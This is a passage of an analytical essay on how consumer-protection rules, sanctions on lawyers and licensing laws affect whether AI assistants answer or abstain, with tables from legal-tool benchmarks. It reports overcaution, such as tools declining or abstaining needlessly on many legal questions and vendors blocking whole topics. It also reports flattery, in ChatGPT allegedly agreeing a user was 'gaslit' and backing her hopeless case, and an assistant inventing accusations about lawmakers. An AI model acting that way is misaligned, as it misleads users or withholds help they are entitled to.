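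DeepSeek already displayed notices saying that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only", but they were in English. It offered to replace them, and the authority accepted its commitments on 16 December 2025. The decision, AGCM (2025), describes a permanent Italian notice below the chat box telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies. The same message appears on the sign-up page, and answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance carry an extra notice to check them.

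DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, adjusting the model through further training and giving it access to reliable sources. This is the only commitment in the Italian cases that might change what an assistant answers. The authority welcomed it, but said that the notices and translated terms were enough to resolve its complaint. As PPC Land points out, DeepSeek must report that it has carried out the measures, but it doesn't have to show that errors have fallen by any particular amount. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out. If it breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it between 10,000 and 10 million euros, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches.

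The French developer Mistral argued that everybody knows AI systems hallucinate, and said that its assistant's answers generally advised users, where necessary, to check them or consult a specialist. Such advice comes closer than any banner to expressing doubt about a particular answer. In its decision of 17 February 2026, AGCM (2026) accepted a permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes, and praised the notice's wording, visibility and link to the terms of service, but didn't discuss the merits of the advice within answers. On a phone, where space is short, the notice says only that answers may contain errors.

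The third case concerned Nova AI, a Turkish company's app that gives users access to several other developers' chatbots. Besides adding a warning, the company agreed to make clear that it doesn't combine or process the chatbots' replies. That could affect users' trust, since someone who thinks several models agreed on an answer has more reason to believe it. In *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (30 April 2026), AGCM announced that it had closed all three cases without finding an infringement.

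A vendor's lawyer would conclude from these decisions that a clear one-sentence warning in the user's own language is enough. Such a warning costs almost nothing and doesn't change how confident the assistant must be before it answers. The extra notice on sensitive subjects is a small improvement, but it has the same limits as the subject-specific warnings that the Hangzhou court wanted.

### The New York bill

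New York's legislature tried to make such a notice compulsory. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, proposed the idea after Meta's assistant generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers in 2024, including both of them. Their bill, which passed almost unanimously, would have required anyone who owned, operated or licensed a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate".

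Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" covering every system regardless of context. The bill would have applied to artistic and expressive material that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought this might violate constitutional free speech protections. Trade groups for companies such as OpenAI and Meta had made a similar argument in lobbying against it. Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on wording flexible enough for different platforms. He hoped to reach a compromise with her in 2027, since the main thing was that they both saw a need for some sort of disclosure.

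Hochul's objection is fair for a program that writes poems, but less persuasive for an assistant answering a question about a senator. A narrower bill could cover only systems that people use for factual answers. That would address her example, but the notice would be no more informative.

The veto probably changed little in practice. ChatGPT already displays such a notice, while Grok's warning is in its terms of service and not on the screen where users type. The notice would also have been a weak remedy for what happened to the sponsors. The false answers were about them, so they would have depended on strangers to read the notice, doubt the accusation and look it up.

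### Whether warnings change what people do

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes, but this made no difference to how they took its advice. Spearing and colleagues found that a message about AI's unreliability as a source made people trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements.

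A trial by Bo and colleagues was slightly more encouraging. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images, with advice from a language model. The trial tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer, and all three reduced excessive trust in at least some conditions. But they generally did not help people follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice. Some participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on the model.

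Measures that give users information about the particular answer seem to work better. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant cited sources, presumably because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of a model's explanations to reflect its actual confidence, and people became better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. In another experiment, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors.

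Few of the experiments involved a company's real customers, and Blanchard and colleagues found none that compared one topic with another. It is therefore unknown whether DeepSeek's extra notice on medical answers makes people more careful about medicine. But the evidence does undermine the assumption behind the Italian decisions that a visible, well-worded warning enables consumers to choose wisely.

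The 100-question example shows why a warning's target matters. Suppose that disregarding an answer leaves a user as badly off as not getting one.

| Warning | What users do | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| On every answer | Ignore it | 20 |
| On every answer | Disregard a quarter of all answers at random | 10 |
| On the 20 weak answers | Disregard half of those answers | 38 |
| On the 20 weak answers | Disregard all of those answers | 56 |
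| On 20 answers chosen at random | Disregard half of those answers | 16 |

A warning on the weak answers does a lot of good even if users heed it only half the time. If everyone heeds it, the total is as high as when the assistant abstains, and a user who has time to check can still use the flagged answer as a lead. If the system can't tell its weak answers from its strong ones, per-answer warnings do slightly more harm than good, as the last row shows.

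### When honesty pays under this regime

In theory, consumer protection law favours a general warning about errors over a confidence label beside each answer, even though the label is more informative. A label that reads "90 per cent confident" is an accuracy claim. A regulator could collect a thousand answers with that label, find that only 700 were right and allege deception, as Texas did over the error rate Pieces advertised. A notice that answers may contain errors is true of every assistant, however bad it is. Mistral's terms go a little further and state that output may "occasionally" be inaccurate, which would be misleading if errors were frequent.

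Verbal hedges such as "I'm not certain about this" are safer for the vendor because they're harder to test, and "I don't know" is safer still. But neither counts in a vendor's favor unless a regulator considers it. Mistral's assistant supposedly advised checking where necessary, and AGCM could have asked how often that advice appeared beside wrong answers. Instead, it settled for the banner, which an official can verify by opening the website.

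The regime is most likely to produce honest abstention when a vendor sells reliability to customers who will pay for it and can check whether they got it. A company that sells AI to hospitals may lose customers if it stops publishing accuracy figures. If it must also disclose how it measured accuracy, it has good reason to stop its product from guessing. But the figures need to include the answer rate, or the vendor can improve them by having the product refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

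The vendor of a free general-purpose assistant, by contrast, rarely needs to advertise an error rate, and its users put little pressure on it to stop guessing. Its easiest way to comply with consumer protection law is to promise nothing specific and display a warning below the chat box. That warning may also help it in a negligence or defamation case, as OpenAI's warnings did in *Walters*, so the vendor would have a reason to display one even if no regulator asked.

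## Sanctions on professionals who file fabricated citations

Lawyers have more reason than most customers to pay for a reliable assistant, because a court can punish them for filing its mistakes. In theory, their demand could lead vendors of legal tools to raise the level of confidence a tool needs before it answers, even though the courts punish only the lawyers. Whether this happens depends largely on what lawyers can find out about the reliability of the tools they buy.

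### From *Mata* to more than 2,000 cases

The best-known case is still *Mata v. Avianca*. Two lawyers with limited access to federal case law used ChatGPT to research a brief in an injury claim against an airline. The brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned them, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He found that they had acted in bad faith, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains.

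*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,203 by 19 October. Of these, 1,264 date from 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support, which is harder to notice than an invented case.

Not all of these entries record sanctions, and most don't involve lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000. Lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. This increase doesn't establish that sanctions fail to deter, because lawyers also used AI more and judges looked harder for invented cases. Nobody knows how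 many filings contain AI research that no one challenged, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases could be rising or falling.

The heaviest penalties are now far above the one in *Mata*. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, penalties totaled $110,204, the largest sum in the database for a case involving an American lawyer. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit imposed a $30,000 fine in March 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Some courts have imposed nonfinancial penalties. In June a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited fabricated material, and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and other misconduct, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended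 for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

Part of the penalty in these cases is for lying. The Cleveland lawyer answered a request for the four cases with 1,395 pages that didn't include them. In *Couvrette*, the judge found a cover-up because the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, while candour, delay and blame-shifting often determine how severe the consequences become. A lawyer who admits the mistake at once can therefore expect to pay much less than the widely reported amounts. This gives lawyers a good incentive to admit mistakes, but a weaker one to check citations or buy a better tool.

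The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct could amount to contempt of court but didn't start proceedings, partly because she was so junior. It also held that guidance alone had not worked, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. The judgment covers how lawyers use AI tools but doesn't address how vendors design them.

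### How a sanction could reach the vendor

The company whose system invented the case is rarely in court, except in suits that accuse a developer of practising law. A sanction on a lawyer therefore doesn't change w, the vendor's cost of a wrong answer, unless lawyers switch to a more reliable product, pay less for an unreliable one, or recover the money from the vendor by contract.

To switch products sensibly, lawyers need to know which ones fabricate citations, but court decisions seldom name the tool. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear more often only because so many lawyers use it.

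Advertising has also been a poor guide. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that some vendors of legal tools claimed to avoid or eliminate hallucinations, and argues that their marketing shouldn't outweigh their disclaimers. In the 114 American cases involving lawyers that she examined, 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Firms of that size are unlikely to test several products on hundreds of questions before choosing one.

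Courts give lawyers no credit for choosing a reputable AI tool. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the legal publisher Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit replied that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". This rule is sensible for lawyers, but it weakens the pressure on vendors to make their tools reliable. A lawyer who checks every citation will avoid sanctions whichever tool she uses, so a more reliable tool benefits her only by saving time.

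Contracts shift little of the cost back to the AI vendor. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms, individual users were supposed to evaluate output for accuracy and not treat it as a sole source of truth. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. For a lawyer paying $20 a month, the cap was $240, less than a tenth of the median payment in Vaquill AI's count. Large firms might negotiate better terms, but they rarely appear in the database.

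Vendors accept more risk when it helps them sell. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, mention Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers whom copyright holders sue over the output of its AI software. They argue that such a promise can attract customers and commit the vendor to preventing the problem. A vendor of legal research could make the same promise about invented citations. It would have a direct reason to let its assistant say it found no authority, but its customers would have less reason to check the citations.

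### What tests of legal tools have found

Lawyers can't choose tools by reliability unless someone measures it. The best-known attempt is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and GPT-4 in 2024. The set included general research questions, questions whose answers depended on a particular place or time, simple factual questions, and questions containing a false assumption that a good answer would correct. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source.

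| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 17% | Over 60% | About 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% | 8% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same headline rate of 17 per cent, but Ask Practical Law AI reached it by giving few complete answers. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that nearly half of those answers were hallucinated, about the same share as for GPT-4. Its caution was therefore hardly more selective than a topic ban. A lawyer who saw only the headline rates would think the two products equally good.

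These results are out of date because vendors have changed their products and the models behind them. The newer tests below cover general-purpose models and systems that researchers built themselves, so they can't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The rate fell from around 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 per cent with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. GPT-3.5 invented far more of its citations, but it mostly cited landmark cases, which are easier for a reader to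 recognise.

These rates allow a rough estimate of what a more accurate tool is worth to a lawyer who checks nothing. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 49 per cent chance of containing an invented case at GPT-5.1's rate and a 12 per cent chance at GPT-4o's best rate. If one in ten briefs with an invented case leads to a $3,000 penalty, the expected penalty per brief is about $150 with GPT-5.1 and $35 with GPT-4o, so this lawyer should be willing to pay around $110 more per brief to use GPT-4o. But she would have to know the rates, because she would choose the wrong model if she assumed that the newest was the most reliable.

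Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil law. Between 8 and 48 per cent of answers contained at least one claim that the reference answer contradicted or didn't support. On the data protection questions, the system combining GPT-5 with a keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, more than any other, and 20 per cent of its answers contained such a claim. A system using a small Llama model made about nine claims per answer, and 48 per cent of its answers contained one. The GPT-5 system therefore didn't achieve its lower rate by making fewer claims. This measure leaves out how often each system answers at all, which a buyer would still need to know.

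### Whether tools that invent less also answer less

Demir measured both kinds of error on 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick that case's holding from a list. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so the correct response was "none of these". Demir tested six ordinary language models and four decision models, a type that became popular in September 2026 and gives a probability for each option instead of writing text.

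| Model | Picks a wrong case when none is right | Abstains although the right one is there | Wrong picks over all passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | 19% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini (older) | 86% | 2% | 48% |

Jev is the safest by the first column alone. The last column, which follows from Demir's other figures, also counts the wrong options that the models chose when the right one was available. By that measure, Jev is hardly better than Gemini, but it abstains needlessly six times as often. Jev's extra caution therefore helped its users very little, while Gemini seldom chose wrongly or abstained needlessly. All these models are fairly cheap, and the language models ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models may do considerably better.

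With any one decision model, though, raising the threshold still loses some right answers. Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of passages and raised needless referrals to a person from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. The check added about 1 per cent to the cost. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation costs the lawyer just 8 per cent more than an unnecessary lookup, and one that leads to a sanction costs far more than that.

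Demir also found that when a wrong citation counts as ten times as bad as a needless lookup, the best policy for most pairs of models refers more than half of the passages to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2 per cent or less. A lawyer who fears sanctions might reasonably want a tool that refers that many passages for an appeal, but far fewer for a first look at a problem. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should make this choice, and that tests should report both wrong citations and needless lookups so that users can choose.

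### When the expert should pay and when the developer should

De Chiara and colleagues built a mathematical model of the problem that sanctions create. An expert, such as a lawyer deciding whether to take a case to trial, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option benefits the expert, but in bad circumstances it does greater harm to someone else. An AI system recommends one of the two options. Its recommendation is right unless it hallucinates, in which case the recommendation is random and right half the time. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations less frequent, but the expert can't see how much it has spent.

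If the expert pays for the harm, she checks exactly when checking is worth its cost to society. But the developer invests nothing in improvements, because customers won't pay more for improvements they can't see. If customers could see them, making the expert pay would produce the right amount of both investment and checking. This result formalizes the problem with sanctions on lawyers and shows how important published tests are for making improvements visible to customers.

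If the developer pays for the harm, it invests to reduce its expected damages. The expert may then follow the recommendation without checking it, since the developer will cover any harm.

The paper illustrates this with invented numbers. The risky option is worth 4 to the expert. In bad circumstances, which occur 30 per cent of the time, it does 20 units of harm to someone else and the expert loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 per cent of hallucinations. These numbers, combined with the paper's formula for the cost of better accuracy, give the following values to society after all costs.

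| Recommendations that are right before any investment | Expert pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Expert checks: 1.12 | Accuracy rises to 82%, nobody checks: 0.99 |
| 82.5% | Expert checks: 1.58 | Accuracy rises to 88%, nobody checks: 1.58 |
| 90% | Expert checks: 2.04 | Accuracy rises to 95%, nobody checks: 2.19 |

When the system is weak, it is better to make the expert pay for the harm, because her checks prevent so much of it. As the technology improves, there are fewer hallucinations to catch, and the developer's investment becomes worth more than the checks. Above roughly 95 per cent, the expert wouldn't check even if she had to pay for the harm, so making her pay achieves nothing. It becomes better to make the developer pay at 82.5 per cent, but that figure comes from invented numbers, so we can't use it to judge whether legal tools have reached that point.

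The model probably understates how careful lawyers would be if developers paid. In this example, the expert's reputation matters too little to make her check. A lawyer who could be named in a published sanction has much more to lose. De Chiara and colleagues find that experts with enough at stake may check even when the developer pays, sometimes more than they should. On the other hand, checking never raises a false alarm in the model. The best automated citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested caught 84 per cent of the errors they had planted, but judging by its scores, about three in five of its warnings were false, though a few of these may have flagged real mistakes in the original briefs.

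When the developer pays, better checking may also lead it to invest less in accuracy, because it expects the expert to catch the hallucinations. The law doesn't have to make only one of them pay. Courts could keep sanctioning lawyers while developers bear part of the clients' losses, or bear them only when the lawyer has checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that a larger share of liability for the expert improves checking and a larger share for the developer improves accuracy.

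### A system that cannot abstain

The AI system in the model always recommends one of two options and cannot answer "I don't know." The expert therefore has to spend resources to get information that such an answer might have given her for free.

That omission matters even with the paper's own numbers. If the system could detect 80 per cent of its own hallucinations and abstain, the expert would take the safe option in those cases, as she does when a check exposes a hallucination. With the weakest system in the table, the value to society would then be 1.24 even if nobody checked or invested anything, which is better than either rule achieves without abstention.

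The model also can't show excessive refusal, because the developer in it can reduce expected damages only by improving accuracy or by charging so much that nobody buys the system. The table may therefore overstate the case for making developers pay as the technology improves.

Some vendors of legal tools already exclude whole tasks. In a press report that Currier reproduces, Westlaw executives said their tool doesn't write briefs because they believed AI wasn't yet capable of the complex reasoning involved. They may have been concerned about customers facing sanctions, or may simply have had a low opinion of the technology at the time. Because the limit applies to a type of work, we can't tell from it how often the tool declines to answer a research question.

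Sanctioning the lawyer has a different weakness that the model leaves out. A lawyer notices every abstention immediately, but notices an invented case only if she looks it up. If she tries two tools for a week and checks little, the one that sometimes returns no case will look worse, and she may buy the one that always produces a case. Sanctions favour the tool that abstains instead of inventing cases only if lawyers check the answers while they are choosing, or if somebody publishes how often each tool invents a case and how often it abstains needlessly.

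## Laws that penalise professional advice from a chatbot

Many people who ask an assistant about the law have no lawyer to check its answer. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 per cent of the court papers filed by people representing themselves. Licensing laws penalise advice because of who gives it, so a vendor might break them even if its assistant's answer is careful and correct.

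### A charge on every answer

Suppose every answer on some subject exposes the vendor to an expected legal cost c, whatever its quality. Answering is then worth c less to the vendor than before, while silence is worth the same, so the answer threshold becomes

p ≥ (w − a + c)/(b + w).

Damages for wrong answers can bring the threshold close to 1 but never up to it, because a vendor that is certain of its answer expects to pay nothing. But if the charge per answer, c, exceeds a + b, the threshold is above 1 and the vendor refuses even when it is certain.

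In the invented example, the vendor earns 0.3 from a right answer and loses 0.2 when it declines, so a + b is 0.5.

| Charge per answer (c) | Threshold if the vendor pays no damages | Threshold if it pays for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below zero | 0.886 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.909 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.955 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.977 |
| Above 0.5 | Never answers | Never answers |

A charge of about 0.4 brings a vendor that pays no damages to society's threshold of 0.76, but a legislature would choose that figure only by luck. A charge slightly more than a quarter larger would stop the assistant from answering at all.

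In the 100-question example, a vendor that faces a charge between 0.26 and 0.48 and no damages answers the 80 strong questions and abstains on the 20 weak ones, which is the best outcome for society. But it loses money on the subject at every point in that range. The vendor of a general assistant might accept the loss to keep its users, while a company that sells only legal answers would close. Once the charge is high enough to make a vendor refuse every question, the vendor gains nothing by making its assistant more accurate.

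In practice, c is usually a large penalty multiplied by a small chance of incurring it. A vendor that gains five cents by answering instead of refusing should refuse if more than one answer in 200,000 leads to a $10,000 penalty.

Licensing laws protect clients, who often can't judge the advice they get and may be harmed before a lawsuit can help them. Kalish quotes an Illinois court that said in 1841 that the state's licensing law protected litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". People who qualify for a licence may then advise freely, but a chatbot can't get one however good it becomes, so the same law works as a ban on its advice.

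### New York's Senate Bill 7263

Senator Gonzalez, who also sponsored the vetoed bill on accuracy warnings, introduced the best-known proposal to apply this idea to chatbots in April 2025. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the companion bill in the New York State Assembly, retains the original wording. It prohibits a chatbot's proprietor from letting the chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The ban covers law and 13 groups of professions, including medicine, pharmacy, psychology and engineering. It doesn't include accountancy, so it mostly wouldn't have applied to questions about tax returns.

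The condition that follows the quoted words narrows a ban that would otherwise seem to cover any real answer about health or law, because giving people general information isn't usually unlicensed practice. In 1967 New York's highest court ruled that Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, had not practised law by publishing a bestselling book of advice and forms for avoiding probate. The book addressed the public, and Dacey had no relationship with any particular reader, whereas an assistant replies to one person about her own situation.

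A cautious vendor could therefore keep giving general information but stop applying it to the user's facts. A tenant could still learn that a New York landlord normally has 14 days to return a deposit, but not whether her own landlord had missed the deadline. Such a reply may withhold the part she needed, though it is neither a bluff nor quite a refusal.

The proprietor is whoever "owns, operates or deploys" the chatbot, including a government body. Developers that only license their technology to a proprietor are exempt. OpenAI would have been liable for what ChatGPT told the public, but not for what a hospital's assistant built on an OpenAI model said. Hospitals and other deployers would probably have barred their chatbots from discussing certain subjects.

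A proprietor also couldn't avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine, though it still had to display a notice saying so, in text at least as large as any other on the website. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, objected in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* that an operator could still be liable if its chatbot openly said it was not a doctor, and called this "strict liability for honest conduct".

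That description is nearly right, but the bill let people sue only for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful. If an assistant recommends the correct dose of a medicine and the patient recovers, she has no damages to sue for. If it recommends the wrong dose and injures her, the vendor is liable however careful it was. In these two cases, the bill works like strict liability. It raises w, the cost of a wrong answer, and leaves c at zero.

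The charge on right answers comes from a third kind of case, in which the advice was sound but the outcome was bad, such as when a patient has a rare reaction to a correct dose. The vendor would have a good defence under negligence law, but under the original bill the patient could argue that it had no right to advise her at all and should pay for the consequences. If 2 per cent of answers led to an unavoidable loss of 4 units and courts made the vendor pay for it, c would be 0.08. A vendor already paying for all the harm from its errors would then raise its threshold from 0.886 to about 0.905. The cost of defending weak claims would raise the threshold further, as would legal fees, since a vendor that knows its assistant answers medical questions may struggle to show that a violation wasn't wilful.

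Law firms expected a larger effect than these numbers suggest. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicts that proprietors might tightly filter their legal and health chatbots or abandon them. The firm points out that courts would have had to decide what "substantive" and "practice" mean for a chatbot. Vendors would have had to choose their thresholds before those rulings, and that uncertainty makes a whole-topic ban more attractive. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, similarly thinks the bill might expose deployers to lawsuits more than it would stop unlicensed practice. Both forecasts come from firms that advise such companies.

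The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI also backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), though the committee spoke only for itself. Lawyers see the damage that bad legal advice does, but they also gain if fewer people can get advice elsewhere.

### How the bill changed and where it stopped

Gonzalez (2026) described her bill as narrower than its original text. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, she said people could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot didn't present itself as a licensed professional. She had in mind chatbots that invent medical licences, and said some had given users false licence numbers. But Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* points out that the original text imposed liability even if the chatbot never falsely claimed to hold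 a licence.

The sponsors rewrote the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) on 26 May 2026. Under the new version, an operator must not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional. The bill no longer allows private lawsuits. Instead, the attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice and impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator isn't liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

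The revised bill would affect the answer threshold very differently. A chatbot's claim to be a licensed doctor is always false, so a vendor can suppress it without losing any useful answers and keep answering medical questions as before. That avoids needless refusals, but the bill would do nothing about an invented drug dose from an assistant that never claimed to be a doctor.

The Business Council had asked for an impersonation test. It had also suggested a safe harbour for assistants that identify themselves as AI, claim no licence and refer users to a professional for definitive advice, but the sponsors left this out. A vendor could have met the referral condition by adding the same referral to every answer. Like a blanket warning, that would have given the vendor no reason to make its assistant abstain instead of giving weak answers.

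Neither version became law in 2026. A Senate committee approved the original six to none in February, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical*. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill reached third reading, the last stage before a floor vote, on 4 March but returned to the rules committee on 5 June. Legislators adjourned that week, and the bill's history records no Senate floor vote. In August Gonzalez reintroduced the narrower text as a new bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and added teachers to the professions it covers. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of the year, so supporters will have to introduce the bill again in January 2027.

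New York did pass a narrower restriction for children. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It bars companion chatbots from using a dozen features with anyone under 18. When the bill passed, City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) described unsupervised therapy as one of them. The attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data. A vendor facing a possible shutdown will probably avoid anything that resembles therapy for teenagers.

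### Laws in force in California and Illinois

Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One, Senate Bill 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs, and exempts customer service bots. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the law's main duties. Operators must have a protocol for detecting and preventing talk of suicide or self-harm, and must refer suicidal users to crisis services. They must also tell children that they are talking to an AI and suggest a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

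California's Assembly Bill 489 bars companies from using terms in an AI system or its advertising that imply that a licensed human is providing the health care or advice. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. Like the revised New York bill, the law lets an assistant explain symptoms as long as it doesn't call itself a doctor.

Illinois goes further for therapy. An act that took effect in August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions for them. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation without showing that anyone was harmed.

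| Law or bill | What triggers liability | Must someone be harmed? | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bill, original text | Advice reserved for licence holders | Yes | Give general information only |
| New York bill, revised text | Posing as a professional | No | Never claim a licence |
| California, health titles | Terms implying a licensed human | No | Remove the terms |
| California, companion chatbots | Operating without the required safeguards | Yes, for private suits | Send crisis-line details |
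| Illinois, therapy | Offering therapy through AI | No | Leave the state or stop offering therapy |

The Illinois act comes closest to a charge per answer, because it applies regardless of the quality of the therapy. Illinois also provides the clearest example of a service withdrawing. Ash, a counselling app from Slingshot AI, blocked users in the state and urged them to write to their legislators, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. Other app makers told reporters that they were changing nothing until the law became clearer. Slingshot complained that the act had banned apps like Ash but not general chatbots. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real. The company behind a general assistant that never advertises therapy can argue that it isn't offering any, although people use the assistant for the same conversations. The act may therefore remove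 products designed for distressed users and send those users to general assistants.

Changes to written terms are weaker evidence, because a vendor can forbid a use, which may help it in court, without changing the threshold at which its chatbot answers. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published revised usage policies that barred people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice without a professional's involvement. Many people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

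### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A pending case tests whether old licensing laws already cover chatbots. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges unlicensed practice of law, interference with a contract and abuse of the court process.

Graciela Dela Torre claimed long-term disability benefits from Nippon Life and settled her case in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer explained that she had signed away the right to do so. She allegedly gave the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT agreed that she had. Kalish recounts that she dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that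 Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

If these allegations are true, ChatGPT endorsed a hopeless case and harmed someone who never used it. But the licensing claim doesn't depend on the advice being wrong. The complaint relies on an Illinois definition of legal practice that includes "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Under that definition, OpenAI would have been practising law just as much if ChatGPT had correctly told Dela Torre that her lawyer was right and her case was over. Nippon Life would then have had no reason to sue, because the advice would have saved it money. According to the complaint, ChatGPT passed the bar examination with a score of 297, but that doesn't give it a licence.

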